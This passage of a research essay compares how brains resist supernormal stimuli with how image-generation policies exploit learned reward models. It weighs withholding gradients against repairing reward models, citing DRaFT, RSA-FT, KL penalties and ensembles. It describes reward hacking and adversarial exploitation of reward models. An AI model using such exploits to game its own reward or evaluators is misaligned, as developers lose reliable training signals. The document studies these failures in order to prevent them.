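Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested this kind of search on artificial neurons because running as many experiments on real ones would have been impractical. In the 2019 work, Ponce's group ran the search on 400 units of an image-recognition network, with 10,000 presentations each. The evolved images usually activated the units more strongly than any of the 1.4 million photographs used for comparison. Most of the gain came within about the first 4,000 presentations, roughly as many as there are numbers in the code. A search without gradients is therefore slow, but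 it can succeed within a few hours.

### Are these images exploits?

A gull chick's pecking has an obvious purpose, so we can say when it goes wrong, but a cortical neuron's response usually has no obvious purpose. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes a single neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If nobody knows what the neuron's response should mean, a strong response to a synthetic image isn't clearly a mistake.

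Most cortical neurons also aren't innate detectors. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes argues, their preferences come largely from experience. The neuron that preferred the masked carer fits this, since the genome can't specify a hospital mask. These experiments show how well a score-only search works on biological neurons, but it is less certain that an innate detector in the brainstem would respond the same way.

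The amygdala, which helps to evaluate threats and rewards, seems closer to what we want. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for images that raise the amygdala response predicted by a model fitted to brain recordings. A high predicted response could partly reflect the model's errors. Byrnes also puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem. A search on the superior colliculus would be a better test.

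### Faint changes

The missing gradient should matter most for exploits that require many small, coordinated changes. The genetic search was unlikely to find these because it was limited to pictures its generator could produce.

An experiment on mice suggests how much the direction of a small change matters. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers found the image that most excited each neuron, then designed altered versions that should excite it nearly as much. They also altered the image in random directions for comparison. The random changes were smaller, but the resulting images drew only about 55% of the response that the designed ones did. An animal making random changes near a neuron's most exciting image would mostly reduce the response.

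*Adversarially Trained Neural Representations Are Already as Robust as Biological Neural Representations* (Guo, Lee et al., 2022) describes a way to look for harmful directions by carrying out adversarial attacks on neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Small changes to an image altered the neurons' activity about as much as similar changes alter the internal activity of adversarially trained networks. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that copying the brain's visual processing would make networks more robust than adversarial training does.

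Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested human perception in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. When they used an ordinary classifier to design small changes to images, people still recognised the objects correctly. When they used adversarially trained classifiers, changes of the same size often made people report a different category, which the researchers could choose. People's apparent immunity to such attacks therefore depended partly on which classifier the attacker used as a surrogate.

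This is probably the best evidence that a missing gradient protects biological vision. People are sensitive to certain faint patterns but rarely come across them by accident, and the researchers needed a model's gradient to find them. But animals also lack the fine control over visual input needed to produce these patterns.

The comparison with adversarially trained networks suggests another reason why faint exploits are rare. If innate detectors are as insensitive to small changes as the monkeys' cortical neurons, faint exploits would be hard to find even for a learner with full gradient access. This could explain some of the protection, though both studies were about object recognition in the cortex.

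### Is anything searching for the flaws?

A comment thread on *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), one of Byrnes's posts on AI risk, offers a different explanation. A commenter pointed out that the human brainstem supervises something much smarter than itself, and asked why the learning subsystem doesn't learn to trick it. Byrnes replied that neither subsystem is an agent with its own goals. But if we say the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat, he wrote, then people defeat that desire when they take Ozempic. He also gave Adderall, melatonin and caffeine as examples.

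The commenter gave the example of a visual classifier for spiders. Some rare inputs probably fool it, but spiders are unlikely to search for them. Someone could dangle a toy spider by a bed as a prank, but people seldom do this. The cortex also does little to exploit the brainstem's visual classifiers, except perhaps when people put up posters of Taylor Swift. On this view, the classifier keeps working because hardly anything tries to fool it.

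The spider detector isn't a good test of that view, because it triggers fear. A learner trying to raise its reward has no reason to look for images that trigger the detector. It would gain more by silencing the detector or avoiding spiders. Detectors that produce pleasure do give the learner a reason to search for inputs that trigger them. People put a lot of effort into making food taste better, and saccharin is one result.

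Byrnes's drug examples also differ from supernormal stimuli because they act on signals inside the body rather than on sights or sounds. Ozempic mimics a gut hormone that signals a recent meal, and caffeine blocks the receptors for a chemical that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Somebody who takes Ozempic usually wants to be thinner or healthier and is willing to lose some pleasure from eating, so this isn't a learner raising its own reward score either. But the drugs show that people can get around an innate drive without gradients, given enough time and help from others.

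The commenter thought this help mattered because drugs, posters and toy spiders are the products of many people working together, whereas the puzzle was why a single brain's learning subsystem doesn't find exploits by itself. The commenter guessed that the steering subsystem may borrow some of the learning subsystem's abilities, that evolution has had a long time to fix the errors, or that some errors remain. In the post itself, Byrnes says that the classifiers behind human social instincts, such as one that detects human voices, are probably simple and don't have to be perfect.

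### What else could protect a detector?

Researchers can test how much the missing gradient matters by keeping it unavailable and changing another factor. If exploitation then becomes much more common, that factor had provided at least part of the protection.

Control of the input is the easiest to change. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a small electric current into parts of their brains. Some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. They had gained no gradient access, but trial and error was enough once they had a way to produce the reward. The current bypasses the detectors, though, so this is only indirect evidence about them. A closer test would let an animal change a picture on a screen and measure whether it learned to produce versions that excite an innate detector more than any natural sight does. If the animal had full control and plenty of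 time but still failed, the missing gradient would become a more likely explanation.

Movement may also make visual exploits hard to sustain. When Ponce's group changed the size, position or rotation of images, the neurons' ranking of natural images changed less than their ranking of evolved ones. An animal that came across an evolved image might lose the extra response when it moved its eyes.

An animal also gets few trials. The search in the monkeys took up to 10,000 presentations of synthetic images. A person who saw one spider a day would need 27 years to see that many, and couldn't choose what the next spider looked like. This explanation overlaps with the missing gradient, which protects best when trials are scarce.

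Missing gradients and scarce trials lead to different predictions about detectors that animals use at different rates. A person tastes food many times a day but may rarely meet a predator. If scarce trials are the main protection, people should find far more exploits of taste than of rarely used detectors, even though they lack gradients for both. The long history of sweeteners and flavourings fits this prediction, but taste is also easier to control and more pleasant to experiment with.

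Learned predictions could reduce the number of real trials a search needs. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses models of macaque neurons ("digital twins") to screen more than a million images without having to show them all to a monkey. If brains search their own predictions similarly, counting an animal's real encounters underestimates how much searching it can do.

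Some exploits harm the body. A chick that pecks at a red rod all day goes hungry, and an animal that eats too much feels ill. Sham-feeding experiments remove the harmful effects of overeating. *Absence of Satiety During Sham Feeding in the Rat* (Young, Gibbs and colleagues, 1974) describes rats fitted with a tube that drained liquid food from the stomach as they drank. The rats kept drinking instead of stopping after a normal meal. Their taste detectors had not changed and they still had no gradients, so feedback from the gut was what normally stopped them. The harmful effects of other exploits may be harder to remove, but comparing behavior with and without them should still work.

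Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, makes a biological detector less frozen than a frozen reward model. If habituation protects the detector, an exploit should work at first, then fade, and work again after a rest. If the missing gradient protects it, the animal should rarely find an exploit, but one supplied by somebody else should keep working. The cuckoo fits the second pattern better, since its hosts keep feeding it for weeks. In the monkey experiments, responses to the reference images were stable or fell slightly during a session, while responses to the evolved images kept rising, so habituation was too weak to stop the search, at least over a few hours. In Tinbergen's first experiments, it may have been strong enough to reverse the order of the colours.

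If one drive depends on several detectors, an exploit may have to fool all of them. If each of three detectors accepts one fake in 100 and their errors are independent, only one fake in a million will pass all three. This protection depends on how the brain combines the signals. If it adds them, as reed warblers roughly seem to do with mouths and calls, a very strong signal from one detector can make up for a weak signal from another. An experimenter could silence one detector and measure whether exploits of the drive become easier to find.

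Related detectors can also fail together. When Ponce's group evolved images to raise the average response of up to 32 nearby sites, firing increased at 61% of the individual sites in one monkey and at more than 90% in two others. Many neighbouring sites prefer similar images, so their errors are probably far from independent. Detectors that use different senses should give better protection.

Evolution can also repair a detector over many generations, because animals that fall for a common exploit leave fewer descendants. If this is the main protection, old exploits should be rarer than new ones, and animals should resist only the exploits that their ancestors faced. Cuckoo hosts provide some evidence. Davies and Brooke found in the 1980s that meadow pipits in Iceland, where cuckoos don't breed, were less likely than British ones to reject eggs unlike their own. Both populations lack gradient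 access, so it can't explain the difference, and a history of contact with cuckoos is the obvious candidate. In Australia, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found that superb fairy-wrens abandon some nests that contain only a cuckoo chick, so hosts can also evolve defences that act after the egg hatches.

Biological detectors have no such defences against new exploits. In 1983 Gwynne and Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which are larger than female beetles and have a similar colour and a bumpy, shiny surface. Neither the beetles nor the people who designed the bottle had searched for this exploit.

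## Should designers withhold gradients or repair the reward model?

A developer who owns a reward model can imitate the brain by training the policy on scores alone, even though the gradient is available. Alternatively, the developer can use the gradient and either correct the reward model's errors or limit how much the policy can gain from them.

### What withholding buys and what it costs

The best argument for withholding gradients is that it can work against errors nobody has found yet, which developers can't repair. Training on scores alone usually slows the policy's approach to both known and unknown faults. In the image experiments, it needed about 1.3 to 200 times as much data as training with gradients to reach a similar score. Its random sampling can also average out the narrowest errors, and people get more chances to inspect the outputs before quality has fallen far.

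Withholding gradients increases computing time. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with DRaFT for four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours per run. If score-only training took 1.4 to 29 times as long, as it did in the comparisons on image generators, the same run would need between about 45 and 920 GPU-hours. Adding noise to a gradient run gives some of the same benefit with much less computing time.

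Withholding gradients also leaves the reward model's faults in place. If a score-only run ends before exploitation begins, another team that later trains for longer on the same reward model or fits a surrogate to its scores gets no warning from that run.

### Exploits as test results

Clark and colleagues see the speed of gradient methods as an advantage. They argue that exploitation reveals deficiencies in a reward, and that finding these efficiently is a crucial step in fixing them. Methods like DRaFT could therefore help people develop better reward models. If a fault appears within an hour and a half on four chips, finding it takes little compute.

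Their experiment with mice that a classifier labeled as cats is a small example of such a test. They take the cat-like textures as a sign that the classifier relies too much on texture. Other researchers had already found this bias by different means, so the gradient run had found a real weakness in the classifier.

Jena and colleagues dispute part of the argument. Clark's main example of exploitation was the collapse to a single high-scoring picture, but Jena's group proves that a generator free to produce any distribution of pictures would collapse under any reward model, even a perfect one. The generator maximises its average score only by making the top-scoring picture every time, or any mixture of pictures that tie for the top score. Switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor didn't help because the altered predictor is another reward to maximise.

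The proof doesn't depend on how the generator learns. Score-only training has the same optimum, so withholding gradients can only slow the collapse. Correcting the scores of individual pictures wouldn't prevent it either. A KL penalty does change the optimum. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal generator makes each picture with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ),

where π₀ is the original generator. If two pictures were equally likely at first and one scores a point higher, the ideal generator makes the better one 2.7 times as often when λ is 1, but about 22,000 times as often when λ is 0.1.

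Clark's argument still holds for faults such as grain or exaggerated colour. If people dislike a picture that the reward model rates highly, the score is wrong, and more training data might correct it. A good test should check individual pictures for wrong scores and whole batches for loss of variety, because the two problems need different remedies.

### Gradients for testing, scores for training

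A developer could use gradients to find faults and keep them out of the run that produces the final policy:

1. Train a disposable copy of the policy with reward gradients, saving it at regular intervals.

2. Show people outputs from each saved version next to outputs from the original, and find where their ratings start to fall.

3. Add the overrated outputs to the reward model's training data as examples of bad ones, and retrain it.

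4. Repeat until new test runs find few faults.

5. Train the real policy on the repaired model's scores alone, and check its outputs for the kinds of fault that the tests found.

The last step should make inspection more effective, because people are better at spotting a fault if they know what to look for.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Clark and colleagues suggest using gradients for testing, but they also used them to train their final generators. Bukharin and colleagues added overrated answers to a language reward model's training data, but found those answers using only scores. Agrawal and colleagues used gradients to find inputs that their world model got wrong, retrained it on those inputs, and then used gradients again for planning. It is unclear whether anyone has combined gradient testing with score-only training of the final policy.

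A gradient test could miss faults that matter. In the ripple example, the gradient learner stopped at the first false peak and reached nothing beyond it. A generator that has collapsed to one picture also reveals little about how the reward model scores other pictures. Several test runs with different amounts of noise, some with a KL penalty, would explore more of the reward model. A test could also find narrow faults that score-only training would never reach, and fixing those would be wasted effort if nobody uses the gradient again.

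Repeatedly repairing the reward model has its own risk. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. If the people who label the test outputs miss a fault in the first round, they may miss it in every round, and the retrained reward model will learn to accept it. The developer therefore needs some judges who take no part in the repair.

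Some faults also take more than extra examples to fix. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the reward model can't distinguish them, it needs more information, such as a check of each step in the proof. Smoothing its scores or hiding its gradient won't help it tell them apart.

### Training on the worst score nearby

Kim and Sim leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses its gradient. They start from the comparison with adversarial attacks. If a tiny change to a picture raises its score a lot, the rise probably doesn't reflect better quality, so the reward model should be least reliable where its score changes most steeply. Their measure of this, called sharpness, is the average drop from a picture's score to the worst score nearby:

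S = E[r(x) − min r(x + ε)],

where the minimum covers all changes ε of length less than ρ. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so they take one step of length ρ against the gradient. When ρ is small, the drop is about ρ times the gradient's length, so sharpness mostly measures how long the gradient is.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness alongside the scores from two other reward models. Greater sharpness went with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. The theory predicts this, but the measurements were taken as training progressed, and two quantities that drift in opposite directions over that time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Comparing sharp and flat pictures from the same stage of training would be a better test.

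Their method, RSA-FT (Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning), can be added to any reward-gradient method. Each update works as follows:

1. Generate a picture x from the parameters θ. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the picture, then δ = −ρg/‖g‖ is the small change that lowers the score fastest.

2. Do the same for the generator. If h is the gradient of the score with respect to θ, the change to the parameters is ε = −ρ′h/‖h‖, where ρ′ sets its size.

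3. Generate the picture again with the parameters θ + ε, add δ to it and score the result.

4. Backpropagate this score and apply the update to the original θ, treating ε as a constant.

The generator learns from pictures whose reward-model scores have already been lowered by small changes. Each update probably takes close to twice as much compute, because it requires generating the picture twice and backpropagating twice.

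Kim and Sim added this to four gradient methods, all trained on HPSv2. One of them, DRTune, backpropagates through about a tenth of the sampling steps, spread across the process. These are the scores on prompts from the HPSv2 data set, without and with RSA-FT:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
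| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 or 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 or 1.452 |

HPSv2.1 is a later version of the training reward, so only PickScore and ImageReward count as held-out metrics. Two of the ImageReward results are uncertain because the paper reports conflicting scores. DRTune scores 1.452 in the main table but 0.903 in the text and a later table. ReFL scores 0.903 in the main table but 0.932 in the later one, so someone may have copied DRTune's score into ReFL's row. The lower score for DRTune is safer to use, and it reduces the gain from 0.61 to 0.06.

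AlignProp benefited most clearly from RSA-FT. Its PickScore fell below the original generator's without RSA-FT and rose well above it with RSA-FT. But AlignProp without RSA-FT was a weak baseline, since it barely raised even the score it was trained on. ReFL without RSA-FT did better on all three measures than AlignProp with it, so the choice of gradient method mattered more than the smoothing.

RSA-FT also raised the training score in every row. If it only removed false gains, that score should have fallen. Perhaps it also helps training get past narrow false peaks, as noise did in the ripple example, so both the score and real quality can rise further.

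Kim and Sim set both ρ and ρ′ to 0.01, which is puzzlingly small. Unless their code scales the change differently, a change of length 0.01 spread over the 786,432 numbers in a picture alters each by only about 0.00001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. A change that small can flatten only extremely narrow features, so it shouldn't do much about exaggerated colour.

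Changing the generator's parameters may matter more than changing the picture. With AlignProp, changing only the parameters brought the ImageReward score to 0.511, while changing only the picture brought it to 0.453. With DRTune, either change alone slightly lowered PickScore.

The gains were smaller on newer generators. With ReFL, RSA-FT raised ImageReward from 1.039 to 1.111 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 1.151 to 1.168 on Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and Sim acknowledge that they rely mainly on other reward models for evaluation. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but treat the results only as supporting evidence because the group was too small for firm conclusions.

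The runs also had a fixed length of 2,000 or 2,500 updates, so we can't tell from them whether smoothing stops exploitation or only postpones it. Withholding gradients leaves the same uncertainty, but smoothing has much smaller drawbacks. The two approaches can also be combined, and Kim and Sim suggest extending their smoothing method to policy-gradient training.

### Other ways to keep the gradient

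Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and scaling down the learned weights, which differed both in their results and in how much training they required. Early stopping and scaling each need only one training run, because the developer can compare saved versions or scaling factors afterwards. A KL penalty needs a new run for each strength tested.

Jena and colleagues show how much compute that can take. They tried eight strengths at 32 GPU-hours each, or 256 GPU-hours for every combination of generator and reward model. The best strength also varied greatly. With PickScore as the reward model, Stable Diffusion XL made good pictures at a strength of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

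They also suggest why scaling works. If the average score is roughly quadratic around the finished generator, multiplying the learned weights by a factor s has the same effect as training with a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. If this approximation held all the way back to the original generator, scaling would lose only (1 − s)² of the gain in score. A factor of 0.75 would undo a quarter of the change in the weights but lose only a sixteenth of the gain. Clark and colleagues used this factor for a generator trained on three reward models at once, so combining reward models hadn't removed the need for other remedies.

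A KL penalty and scaling restrain every sampling step equally. Jena and colleagues think that early steps need more restraint, because those steps determine which kind of picture the generator makes. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the predictions of the original and the trained generator at each step:

γ(t) · original + (1 − γ(t)) · trained,

where γ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. The original generator therefore controls the composition and the trained one the finish. This requires no extra training, although running both networks could nearly double the cost of making a picture. In the experiments it gave a better balance between reward and variety than either scaling or a KL penalty. Thirty-six people, who cast more than 1,500 votes, also preferred its pictures to plain DRaFT's for variety and quality, but they didn't compare it with scaling.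 Since the trained generator has full control of the last steps, this method probably does little against exploits made of fine detail.

Training on an ensemble of several reward models should help if the models make different errors. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding up their scores isn't enough. The study used reward gradients to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four reward models, whose accuracy in predicting human choices ranged from 60% to 88%. After training on an equally weighted sum, 12.7% of pictures scored higher than the original generator's on all four. Training on the most accurate model alone did slightly better, at 13.7%.

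The paper's own method reached 17.1%. It first makes 50 pictures for each prompt with the original generator and keeps the best combinations of scores as targets. Training then moves new pictures towards these targets, with less force as their scores get close. This works rather like early stopping with a separate stopping point for each prompt.

A vision-language model also checks the pictures at fixed intervals. If it detects early signs of exploitation, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. These removals left only the two most accurate reward models, and training continued with the generator's own best new pictures as targets. Ten people preferred the final pictures to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons. The 17.1% figure is less independent evidence, because the reward models used for training were also used in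 the evaluation.

The automatic checks weaken the argument that inspectors need a slow run. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and Ba and colleagues put the cost of checking at about 0.4% of the cost of training, so a developer can afford to inspect even a fast gradient run often. But the checker may still miss unfamiliar faults. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a language reward model, their automatic judge detected far fewer of the bad answers than people did.

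Adversarial training would repair the reward model, but Kim and Sim consider it impractical for models of human preference because it would require a more powerful network and much more labelled data. They may be right about images, but Bukharin and colleagues did something similar for text with about three times the usual compute. Training image generators using only the reward model's scores can require an even larger increase in compute, and it leaves the reward model's faults in place.

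### When copying the brain makes sense

Withholding gradients makes sense if a limit on queries will end training before the policy reaches the exploits. Laboratory tests and paid ratings often impose such a limit, but they rarely provide gradients anyway. A developer who lets outsiders train against a reward model can impose a limit by returning only scores and capping the number of queries. The cap also limits how much data they can collect to train a surrogate. If the developer released the parameters instead, outsiders could compute as many scores and gradients as they liked.

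Withholding gradients also makes more sense if the policy controls its output directly and the main danger is narrow exploits. Even then, withholding part of the gradient may be enough. Psenka and colleagues found that a planner did better when they blocked the gradients for intermediate states but kept those for actions. Withholding the whole gradient does not guarantee protection either, since a search without gradients found false protein designs within a few hundred steps.

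Withholding gradients is a poor choice if the reward model's faults are broad, queries take little compute and training runs are long. Score-only training can then find the same faults, but the developer discovers them later and after using more compute. Withholding gradients is also the wrong remedy for loss of variety, which calls for a KL penalty or a reward for whole batches.

A developer who withholds only the gradient copies just one of the brain's protections. Animals also have limited control over what reaches their senses, get few trials with most cues and often combine signals from several senses. An image generator trained on scores alone still sets every pixel and may get a million attempts. Developers could copy more of the brain's protections by limiting the number of attempts, restricting what the policy can change and using reward models that rely on different information.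 All three measures also work when gradients are available.

Before choosing either kind of training, the developer should run a gradient test on a disposable policy. If the test reveals a serious, visible fault within an afternoon, the developer should correct the reward model before training.
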